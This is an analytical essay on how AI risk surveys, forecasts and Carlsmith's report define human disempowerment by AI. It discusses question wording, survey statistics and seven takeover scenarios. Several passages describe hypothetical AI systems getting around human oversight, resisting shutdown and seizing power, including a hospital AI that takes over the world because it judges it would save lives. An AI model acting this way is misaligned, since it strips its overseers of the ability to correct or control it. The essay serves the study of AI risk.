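# How surveys and forecasts define human disempowerment by AI

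## What a question about disempowerment has to settle

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence is a possible outcome in which humanity permanently loses control over its future to AI systems or to a few people who command them. Researchers who estimate the dangers of advanced AI often ask for a single probability that covers both this outcome and human extinction. Surveys, forecasting studies, prediction platforms and risk reports have published many such estimates, but they do not all define disempowerment the same way.

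In December 2024 AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked one of the best-known questions about disempowerment: how likely is it that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? The median answer was 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives 1% at the 25th percentile and 25% at the 75th.

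Nobody can tell from the 10% figure whether it includes a future in which an AI permanently takes charge of the world and runs it well by human standards. A researcher who puts 4% on extinction or a cruel AI regime, and another 15% on permanent rule by a kind one, could faithfully answer the question with either 4% or 19%.

People who restate the survey question fill this gap differently. Portfolio warns that the figure is not a probability of extinction, and explains disempowerment as a loss of power that counts as a catastrophe of similar scale. A kind AI government presumably wouldn't count as disempowerment under that description. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 language models and opens by paraphrasing it as extinction "or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity". This paraphrase leaves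 out the word "severe", and without it a kind AI government seems to count. But the title uses the term "existential risk", whose standard definitions exclude such a government.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is easier to define than disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the strict biological sense, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Under that definition, humanity is not extinct while anyone survives, even if billions have died, civilization has collapsed, or the survivors can no longer reproduce. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), uses a slightly looser definition: the catastrophe has to eliminate virtually all humans and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. This difference hardly matters for most forecasts. The time limit matters more, because the chance of avoiding extinction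 for a stated period is different from the chance of avoiding it forever.

Existential catastrophe is a wider idea. In *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper that introduced the term in this context, the philosopher Bostrom included any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He revised the second part in 2012 to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay comparing the main wordings. The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe more briefly in 2020 as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

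Bostrom and Ord differ over whose potential is at stake. Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which plausibly includes an AI built on Earth. If machines replaced humans entirely, his extinction clause might therefore not apply, and whether the outcome was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the machines' future was desirable. Ord uses "humanity" more broadly than the word suggests. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay written for Convergence Analysis, points out that he chose the word because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that he wanted it to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. Machine successors could therefore count as "humanity" under Ord's definition if they were moral agents.

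Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also differ in where the value judgement appears. Bostrom's revised wording makes it explicit with the word "desirable". Ord (2020) leaves it implicit in "potential" and explains it later in *The precipice*, where he divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

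Neither definition includes a condition about who is in charge. Under both, permanent AI rule is an existential catastrophe if and only if it prevents most of the good that could have come. But someone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes a human future good can hold that even kind AI rule destroys most of humanity's potential. Whether they are right is an ethical question that a more precise definition would not settle.

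Requiring the loss to be permanent, as Bostrom's wording does, also causes a problem. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so it seems that no existential catastrophe occurred under Bostrom's wording. But it would be odd to say that the takeover was not one. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

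As an invented example, suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0. If the takeover cuts humanity's chance of a free future from 90% to 3%, expected value drops from 90 to 3, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that drop as a catastrophe. If the last hope of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 3 to 0, and they count a second catastrophe.

"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" also defines the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an "existential eucatastrophe", as an event that greatly increases expected value. Its examples are the origin of life and, possibly, the rise of intelligence. An AI that seized a world heading for ruin and then governed it well would seem to fit too. That takeover could then clearly count as a yes on a question about humans losing power, even though it would be the opposite of an existential catastrophe.

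In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys the choices behind such definitions, including whether to judge an event *ex post*, by how things turn out, or *ex ante*, by the prospects at the time. If a forecasting question requires disempowerment to be permanent, that can never be confirmed *ex post*, but it can be judged *ex ante* on the day of the takeover, though only by relying on somebody's estimate of what comes next.

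Some authors deliberately use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. ÓhÉigeartaigh does so after giving Bostrom's definition of existential risk. This is harmless in a review about what could kill everyone, but it can mislead when a probability covers both extinction and another outcome.

### Two readings of disempowerment

"Disempowerment" has no definition as well established as these. At a minimum it means that humanity loses the power to decide what happens to it, but authors differ on what else the term requires.

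Disempowerment is distinct from both AI takeover and misalignment. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power over the world. An AI is aligned if its aims match what humans value or intend, and misaligned if they don't. The most discussed danger scenario involves disempowerment, takeover and misalignment together. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a highly capable system, not fully aligned, that treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets around it, and then perhaps remakes the Earth's environment with no regard for whether humans survive. But the three don't always occur together. An aligned AI might seize power because it judges that people will be better off, and people might give power away without anyone seizing it.

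On a control-based reading, an outcome counts as disempowerment whenever humans permanently lose final say, however well they fare. On a value-based reading it counts only if the future is also much worse by human values. Every outcome that passes the value-based test passes the control-based one as well, so a person with consistent beliefs can never give the value-based reading the higher probability. The gap between that person's two answers has an exact size:

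P(control-based) − P(value-based) = P(humans permanently lose final say, and the future is not much worse)

Much of what falls on the right-hand side is benevolent AI rule, a future in which AI permanently holds final power and uses it in line with human values. Forecasters who think this future is nearly impossible can ignore the ambiguity, but it could account for most of the answer from a forecaster who expects AI to end up in control and to treat people decently.

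Defining disempowerment as a loss of control makes it easier to check, because observers only need to establish who can overrule whom and don't have to agree on what a good life is. One can also argue that good treatment is worth little to people who have no power to enforce it, since a population that can't remove its ruler depends on the ruler staying kind. The argument for a value-based definition is that these questions group disempowerment with extinction because both are supposed to be terrible, and it would be odd to include a happy world in that group.

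Intuitions about concrete cases don't settle what counts as disempowerment. In a discussion under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, one commenter brings up the Culture, a civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live comfortably but have no power over the Minds, the vastly intelligent machines that run it. The commenter asks whether these people are empowered, pets, or maybe both.

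Even on the value-based reading, disempowerment is narrower than existential catastrophe. Humans can ruin their own future while still in charge of it, and that would not count as disempowerment.

### The details a wording must fix

Whoever writes a question about disempowerment has to decide who loses power: everyone, most people, or only governments. In the totalitarian regime that Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe, nearly every human has lost all say, but a few humans rule, so in one sense the species is as powerful as ever. Conversely, an AI might replace every national government but leave towns, families and firms to run their own affairs.

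A question about disempowerment also has to specify who gains the power that humans lose, if anyone does. It might pass to an AI with aims of its own, to the people who own the AI, or to nobody in particular if markets and automated institutions carry on without anyone directing them. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* asks whether an existential catastrophe has to be a specific event, and whether it has to look catastrophic. "Disempowerment" can include a slow change that nobody notices at the time, whereas "takeover" implies an event.

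Nobody can observe that disempowerment is permanent, so anyone writing a checkable question has to substitute something finite, such as a stated number of years without recovery. They also have to specify whether a slim chance of recovery is enough to make the answer no.

A question about disempowerment also has to specify which causes count, which is easy to overlook. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe: people using AI to fight more destructive wars, AI speeding up dangerous work in fields such as bioscience, and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. A question about anything that "AI advances" cause covers all three, while one about misaligned AI covers only the last. The survey wording that Kauk reused does not separate them, and Kauk also had each model name the most likely primary cause.

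Finally, whoever writes the question has to decide whether disempowerment depends on humanity's consent to giving up power, and whether it depends on how people are treated afterwards. These are separate issues, though authors tend to conflate them. One person may think that humanity isn't disempowered if it hands over power freely, but is disempowered if a usurper takes power, however well the usurper rules. Another may care only about how people live afterwards. If consent matters, the author also has to say whether one generation can consent for all later ones.

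### Survey questions and platform questions

Operationalization means turning a vague idea into a question that people can answer or check. Surveys and prediction platforms do this differently.

In a survey, each respondent settles all of the above alone, and usually no one records how. The published median therefore combines answers to several slightly different questions. Nobody plans to score those answers against later events, so the median goes uncorrected. It is also hard to tell how a change in wording affects the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience of an event at Harvard University and added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% bin, far above anything AI researchers had given as a group. The paper lists the added parenthesis among the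 likely reasons, along with a self-selected audience, answers in bins and the two years between the surveys. The data don't show how much each contributed.

A prediction platform is a website where people bet on questions or submit forecasts, and where someone is meant to settle each question later against what happened. Yes-or-no questions therefore come with resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling them. Forecasters can cite a sentence in the criteria, argue about it in public and ask for a ruling, so the question's meaning depends far less on each forecaster's private interpretation. But the question writer may replace the original idea with something easier to check, and forecasters then have to predict how a judge will read the text as well as what will happen in the world.

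### Seven test scenarios

The following imagined futures differ on the points that a wording has to fix.

1. Extinction. An AI system, or people using one, causes the death of every human being. No *Homo sapiens* survive anywhere, and no successors carry on what humans cared about.

2. Hostile AI rule with human survivors. A misaligned AI seizes the world and keeps it. Millions of people live on in bad conditions because the AI has no reason to finish them off, and they have no way to win back any say.

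3. Benevolent AI rule that nobody authorized. An AI seizes decisive power against the will of governments and the public, and never gives it up. It then governs in line with human values: people live long, healthy and varied lives, but they cannot overrule it.

4. A deliberate, irrevocable handover to an aligned AI. After long public debate, and by a procedure that nearly everyone accepts as fair, humanity transfers final authority to an aligned AI and gives up the means of taking it back. People then live just as well as under the benevolent usurper.

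5. Gradual displacement without any seizure of power. Firms, armies, courts and ministries replace people with AI systems one post at a time, because the systems do the work better and more cheaply. After some decades human decisions no longer affect where society goes, and nobody can reverse it. People may end up poor or comfortable.

6. A permanent human regime that rules through AI. A small group uses obedient AI systems to take over the world, watch everyone and make rebellion impossible for good. The systems have no aims beyond the group's orders.

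7. Reliance on AI advisers that humans can still dismiss. Governments, companies and households follow AI advice on almost everything, and mostly do well by it. They can still refuse the advice or switch the advisers off, and they would manage without them, at some cost.

Several of these futures are very similar. Hostile rule and unauthorized benevolent rule both begin with a seizure of power, but people fare differently afterwards. Unauthorized benevolent rule leads to the same daily life as a deliberate handover, but without anyone having agreed to it.

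The line between dismissible advisers and gradual displacement is the hardest to draw in practice, because heavy use of AI looks much the same in both cases. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that even if everyone has AI write all their code, they have not necessarily lost any power that matters. It suggests that a better sign is whether people merely rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. An investigator can test for that by secretly giving human overseers some decisions they ought to reject and counting how many they approve.

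## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, but it first used the word "disempowerment" in the second survey, in 2022. The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents and included a question about how advanced AI would affect humanity in the long run. Respondents had to assume that there would at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. They divided 100% among five kinds of impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad.

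This question is about how good or bad the outcome is and doesn't mention who holds power. A researcher who expected a benevolent AI government would put that future in one of the good categories, unless they thought losing self-government was a disaster in itself. So the 2016 wording mostly avoids the problem of benevolent AI rule. But "extremely bad" also covers disasters in which humans stay in charge, such as a terrible war fought with AI weapons, and the example of extinction gives only a rough idea of how bad an outcome must be to count.

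AI Impacts kept this question in 2022 and 2023, and added others to find out what respondents had in mind. The new questions all concern the probability of the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause or the deadline:

- The general question, added in 2022, is about "future AI advances" causing this outcome.
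- The control question, also added in 2022, has a narrower cause: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question, added in 2023, is the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that she and her colleagues chose the wording to include scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some *Homo sapiens* are still alive. She concedes that this makes it unclear how much of the reported probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment. She wrote this after the fourth survey closed, so no respondent could have used it as guidance.

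### What the phrase means

The word "similarly" compares disempowerment with extinction, but it could modify both "permanent" and "severe" or only "permanent". If it modifies both, the disempowerment has to be as permanent and as severe as extinction. If it modifies only "permanent", the disempowerment has to be as permanent as extinction and also severe, with no standard for how severe. The first reading seems more natural.

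"Severe" is harder to interpret, because it can describe either how large something is or how much it hurts. In the first sense, as in a severe shortage, disempowerment as severe as extinction would be a loss of all or nearly all power, since dead people have none. People living under an AI they can't overrule would probably qualify, however pleasant their lives. In the second sense, as in a severe punishment, the disempowerment would have to be about as bad for people as dying out, so healthy, contented subjects of an AI government wouldn't qualify.

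For a respondent who expects benevolent AI rule, the question's grammar slightly favours counting it, but the grouping of disempowerment with extinction favours leaving it out. So does Grace's explanation, because a world full of thriving people doesn't look like the end of humanity. Leaving it out is probably the better answer, but counting it is also defensible. Someone who thinks that a species with no say in its own future has ended in the sense that matters could count benevolent rule and still agree with Grace's explanation.

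The control question covers a narrower cause than the general question, which changes which futures qualify. An AI that seizes power against everyone's will and then governs kindly fits both questions equally well. A handover that humanity freely chose fits the control question badly, because people gave up control on purpose. A small group that rules the world through obedient AI doesn't fit it at all, because those systems are under control. That regime could still count under the general question, if a species can be disempowered while a few of its members hold all the power.

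*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, doesn't define "disempowerment" in its main text or specify which kind of severity the phrase refers to. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people take the survey while talking aloud about what they thought the questions meant, but it doesn't report what anyone said about the phrase. The survey takes about 15 minutes, so most respondents probably spent only seconds on the wording.

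### Results for 2022 and 2023

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts recruited authors from two machine learning conferences and got 738 respondents. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at any of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered each of them $50, and 2,778 took part, or 15% of those it could reach. It assigned the three disempowerment questions at random, with no respondent getting more than one. About half got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the others. The table gives Grace and colleagues' results, with standard deviations in brackets after the means.

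| Question | Respondents, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Respondents, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 15.7% (22.1) | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% (23) | 5% |
| Control | 162 | 20.5% (26.2) | 10% | 661 | 19.4% (26) | 10% |
| 100-year | not asked | – | – | 655 | 14.4% (22.2) | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. On the general question in 2023, half the respondents said 5% or less, but the mean was more than 15%.

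The medians are a poor guide to how much the wording matters, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The control question has a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the others, because 51.4% of its respondents answered 10% or higher. If a few of them had answered 5% instead, its median would also have been 5%. The means change more gradually as answers change, so they are more useful for comparing the questions.

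The mean answer to the 100-year question is 1.8 points lower than the mean answer to the general one. It should be lower, because the general question also covers outcomes more than 100 years away. The small gap suggests that respondents either expect most of the danger to come within 100 years or paid little attention to the deadline.

### A narrower question with higher answers

The control question had a higher mean answer than the general question in both years. If human inability to control AI causes the end of humanity, then AI advances have caused it too. The general question also covers other routes, such as people deliberately using obedient AI to kill everyone. So a person with consistent beliefs can't give the control question a higher probability than the general one. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the groups should hold about the same beliefs on average,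 and the control question should have had the lower mean.

In 2023 the gap between the means was 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 points. To see whether chance could explain it, one can work out the standard error of the difference, which measures how far the gap would typically vary if AI Impacts repeated the survey with new random samples. It comes from each group's standard deviation and size:

√(26² / 661 + 23² / 1,321) ≈ √(1.02 + 0.40) ≈ 1.2 points

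The observed gap is about 2.7 times as large as this. If the two wordings drew the same answers on average, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. The gap was larger in 2022, at 4.8 points, but with far fewer respondents the standard error was about 2.7, so that result alone would be weak evidence. Combining the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1.

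These figures understate the effect of the wording, because the general question covers more kinds of catastrophe and should have the higher mean. If researchers actually put 2 percentage points on catastrophes that don't involve a failure of control, the change in wording moved the average by more than 5 percentage points.

The paper's main text describes the answers as mostly consistent and doesn't discuss the reversal, which has at least three plausible explanations. The most familiar is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a general claim that includes it, because the specific story is easier to picture. "Future AI advances" is abstract, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" brings to mind a particular kind of disaster.

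Some respondents may also have taken the inability to control AI as given. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 50% chance that this inability would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The correct answer to the control question is then 15%. If the researcher reads the inability as an assumption, they will answer 50% instead, and a small share of such answers would raise the mean by several points.

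The third explanation is that the control question changed how people interpreted "disempowerment". After reading about an inability to control AI, a respondent could easily take disempowerment to mean the same thing and count every future in which humans permanently lose control. Someone with identical beliefs who got the general question might count only terrible futures. Neither would be reasoning incorrectly, since they would be answering different questions. Part of the 3.2 points would then come from respondents counting futures in which AI rules benevolently. The published figures can't be used to separate the three explanations, and all of them could be true of different people.

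The reversal also complicates Grace's argument for pooling the questions. In a note to the FAQ, AI Impacts reasons that if some people give at least 5% to a narrow version of the risk, one can infer that the whole group would give at least 5% to the risk in general. This inference is valid if people's beliefs are consistent. But the control question had a median of 10%, so by the same reasoning the median for the general question should be at least 10%. The researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

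### Comparing disempowerment with "extremely bad" outcomes

Nearly every respondent in 2023 also answered the older question, in which they divided 100% among good and bad outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for the general question on disempowerment. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of what respondents counted as extremely bad may therefore have been extinction or similar disempowerment, though the medians could also match if respondents had different events in mind for each question.

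The means are also further apart than the medians. The mean was 9.0% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general question. If severe disempowerment is always extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad" should be the higher one, because that older question covers additional disasters and has respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. One possible reason is that some researchers counted futures as disempowerment that they didn't consider extremely bad, such as benevolent AI rule.

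The format of the questions is at least as good an explanation for the gap. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may give something to each, which leaves less for the worst one, while a question only about catastrophe lists no competing good outcomes. The 2022 results also make benevolent rule look less important. That year the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, less than 2 points below the mean for the general question, though only 149 people answered the general question. The gap then grew to 7 points while the wording of both questions stayed practically the same. It seems unlikely that so many researchers came to expect benevolent AI rule in a single year.

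AI Impacts could investigate this further with the answers it already has. A researcher who expects benevolent AI rule and counts it as disempowerment should give a high probability to disempowerment, a low one to the "extremely bad" category and a high one to the good categories. Counting the respondents who fit this pattern would show whether there are enough of them to affect the averages, though it wouldn't prove what they had in mind.

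### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth and latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The number in the title is the size of the final sample. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate fell to 10%.

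The wording seems to have stayed the same, so the same ambiguity affects the newest numbers. AI Impacts tries to keep its questions almost identical across surveys so that it can compare the answers, and Portfolio's Hungarian paraphrase of the general question still pairs extinction with a "similarly" lasting and severe loss of human power.

The median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about 2 points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. For the three questions together, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% among 1,489 respondents, with 51% giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. Because only just over half gave at least 10%, the pooled median depends on a few people's answers, as did the control question's median in 2023. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between the two surveys, but much less than the doubling of the median suggests.

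Portfolio doesn't give separate results for the control and 100-year questions, and the pooled figure doesn't show whether the control question still gets higher answers than the general one. If about half of the respondents got the general question, as in 2023, the other two questions must have averaged about 18%, which could be 18% for each, or 20% for one and 16% for the other.

AI Impacts also warns that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it recruits participants. The answers were also more than a year and a half old when they were published.

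### Criticism of the framing

The best-known criticism of these surveys appeared in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published after the 2023 results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to participate after reading the questions. He argues that many are written from the perspective of people who already believe in AI doom, and focus on how much to worry rather than on careful risk analysis. He also objects that some questions require respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

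This last objection applies to the older question about good and bad outcomes, but not to the general question on disempowerment, which doesn't assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A researcher who thinks it is impossible can give a very low probability.

The survey's results give some support to Dietterich's broader complaint that focusing on catastrophe makes people give it higher probabilities. The same people gave a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes when they had to weigh them against good ones, and about 16% when the general question mentioned only catastrophe. Differences in meaning between the two questions may explain part of the gap, and the results don't show which number is closer to the truth. The medians were the same, so the effect, if there is one, is mostly among people who already gave fairly high answers.

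Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complains that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. More detail might not have lowered the estimates, though. The control question specifies part of a mechanism, and respondents gave it higher probabilities than the vaguer question.

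Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticizes the sample because AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are more likely to respond. Other critics in Scientific American point to funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has worked hard to reduce existential risk from AI.

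Grace replied in the article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover it. In response to the suspicion of bias, she pointed out that she has written about the arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and said that her colleagues' views vary more than people think.

In her later FAQ, she answers the criticism about the sample in more detail. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people didn't know they would get questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median answer to the disempowerment questions was still 5%. AI Impacts also calculates that if the 5%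 who dropped out and the 5% who skipped the question had all been the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

This is fairly strong evidence that the 5% median didn't result from committed worriers responding in large numbers. It doesn't address the criticism about framing, because people who had barely thought about the subject could be especially sensitive to how a question presents it. The FAQ does report that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Grace also accepts that experts' predictions change with the framing and are often unreliable. In the 2023 survey, for example, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but not every occupation until 2116, though the two milestones are nearly the same.

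None of the critics in the article objects that "disempowerment" is undefined. The word usually drops out when people retell the results. Scientific American mentions it once, in a parenthesis, after describing headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey's own paper gives its section on the three questions a title about AI causing human extinction, and AI Impacts shortens the phrase to "human extinction or similar" in a summary of the 2023 results. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that simplifying the results to a risk of extinction can mislead if many respondents had something else in mind. Some respondents did mention other outcomes in their written comments.

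### The Harvard adaptation

The general question also leaves respondents to decide whether governments will intervene. A researcher who thinks unrestrained AI development would almost certainly end in disaster, but expects strict regulation, might give the same 5% answer as one who expects no regulation but thinks the technology is fairly safe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* addresses this point in a parenthesis added to the general question. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the audience of their March 2026 event to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes the answers easier to interpret, because people no longer have to predict what governments will do. But the answers then give the probability of catastrophe if nobody intervenes,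 which can be much higher than the overall probability. The word "external" is also a little unclear, since it leaves open whether companies might slow down on their own or by agreement with one another.

The new instruction doesn't affect the rest of the question. The Harvard version still uses the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" without further explanation, so a person who expected unregulated companies to build a kind AI ruler would face the same choice as before. Kestin and Soares then describe the answers, as Kauk does, as estimates of "existential risk", a term that normally excludes kind AI rule.

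The answer format also became less precise. AI Impacts has respondents type in any number, whereas the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges. One range, 5% to 20%, contains the 2023 medians and means of all three disempowerment questions. A survey with these ranges could easily miss a 3-point difference between two wordings.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved up one range to 60–80%. People who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

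The audience had just heard a talk on how everyone would die, so they may have been thinking mostly of extinction when they answered the second time. If so, the meaning of their answers could have changed even though the wording didn't. Someone might have included benevolent AI rule in their first answer and left it out of their second while becoming more worried about extinction, and the survey would have recorded only the net change.

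## Carlsmith's report and the superforecasters who reviewed it

Respondents to the AI Impacts questions give one probability that people will lose power and that the loss will be severe. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) treats these as separate steps, each with its own probability. Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk. He considers one danger, that AI systems will seek power nobody meant them to have, and states the argument as six premises about what will happen by 2070. His probabilities are in brackets, and the short names come from a later review of the report.

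1. Timelines (65%). It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".
2. Incentives (80%). People have strong incentives to build and use APS systems.
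3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures (65%). Some APS systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment (40%). Some of this power-seeking grows to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity".
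6. Catastrophe (95%). This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so their product is the probability of the whole chain:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Without the last factor, the product is 5.4%. This is Carlsmith's implied probability that power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone by 2070, whether or not the result is an existential catastrophe. Including the catastrophe premise lowers this probability by only about 0.3 percentage points.

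Carlsmith treats these numbers as tentative. Using low and high estimates for each premise gives totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without revising the individual premises. He also treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive.

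### Losing power

The disempowerment premise is about who has power, regardless of how people live afterwards. The power-seeking of many systems can add up to disempowerment, so the premise doesn't require one AI to take over the world. Carlsmith also discusses a compromise in which people can't get rid of misaligned systems and end up sharing power with them. He distinguishes this from losing power entirely, so it wouldn't satisfy the premise, though he doubts it would be stable.

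Carlsmith gives the premise 40% partly because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the disempowerment of everyone. Failures on that scale could also lead to product recalls, new laws and international bans before anything worse happened. But he thinks a world that has let failures reach that scale is already in serious trouble and may not recover in time.

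The total leaves out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so the permanent human regime among the test scenarios doesn't count, even though nearly everyone loses power under it.

Carlsmith doesn't define "disempowering" any further. He admits that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market, but suggests in a footnote that the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 has a clearer meaning. That seems right for the futures he mainly has in mind, where AI systems defeat humanity in a struggle for control. The meaning is less clear for a future where people thrive under an AI they can't overrule.

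### Why catastrophe is a separate premise

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, loosely following Ord, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically reach. He doesn't assume that it is always good for humans to keep power, so he needs another premise to get from disempowerment to a drastic loss of that value.

Carlsmith considers several reasons to expect that misaligned AI systems would create a good future by default, which would make human disempowerment much less bad. One is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might converge on the same goals because those goals are objectively right. He finds this unconvincing. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it smarter won't lead it to discover that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty. Intelligent agents might also converge because cooperation benefits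 them. He finds this harder to assess, but thinks it unwise to count on AI systems being kind for strategic reasons once they are much more powerful than humans. Finally, he mentions that the systems might be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want, or turn out to be partly aligned.

Of these possibilities, only partial alignment is closely related to benevolent AI rule. The others could make the future valuable even if the AI systems had killed everyone. The 5% that Carlsmith leaves for disempowerment without catastrophe therefore isn't an estimate of benevolent rule, because it also includes futures in which machines are happy and no people are left. He says he hasn't thought very much about the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

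Carlsmith stresses that the premise is about unintentional disempowerment. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, and that some of them may justly claim political rights. But he wants humanity to choose that path "on purpose, with full knowledge of what we were doing and why".

This doesn't obviously fit Carlsmith's definition of a catastrophe as a large loss of value. Under that definition, a future that nobody chose isn't a catastrophe if it is as good as the ones people could have chosen. Choice could still matter as a safeguard, because a future that people stumble into is more likely to be bad, or as part of what makes a future good. Carlsmith's closing remarks fit the first reading better. He says humans should avoid losing control before they are mature enough to choose wisely, and that he isn't arguing they have a deep right to power over the systems they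 build.

In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises, the last of which is that misaligned systems disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". The shorter version also gives a probability of about 5%, but it combines whether humans lose power and how bad that would be into one judgement, much as the AI Impacts questions do.

### Benevolent rule, seized or granted

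In the test scenarios, benevolent AIs come to rule either by seizing power without authorization or because humans deliberately hand it to them. A different premise excludes each case from Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

Carlsmith calls an AI's behaviour misaligned if its designers didn't intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. By this definition, an AI can be misaligned even if it cares about people more than its designers do. Suppose an AI built to manage hospitals works out that it could save more lives by running the world, and takes over. Carlsmith assumes that designers generally don't intend their systems to lie or to resist being shut down through the proper channels. The takeover would therefore count as misaligned power-seeking and satisfy the disempowerment premise. It would fail only the catastrophe premise, unless losing self-government destroys most of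 the future's value.

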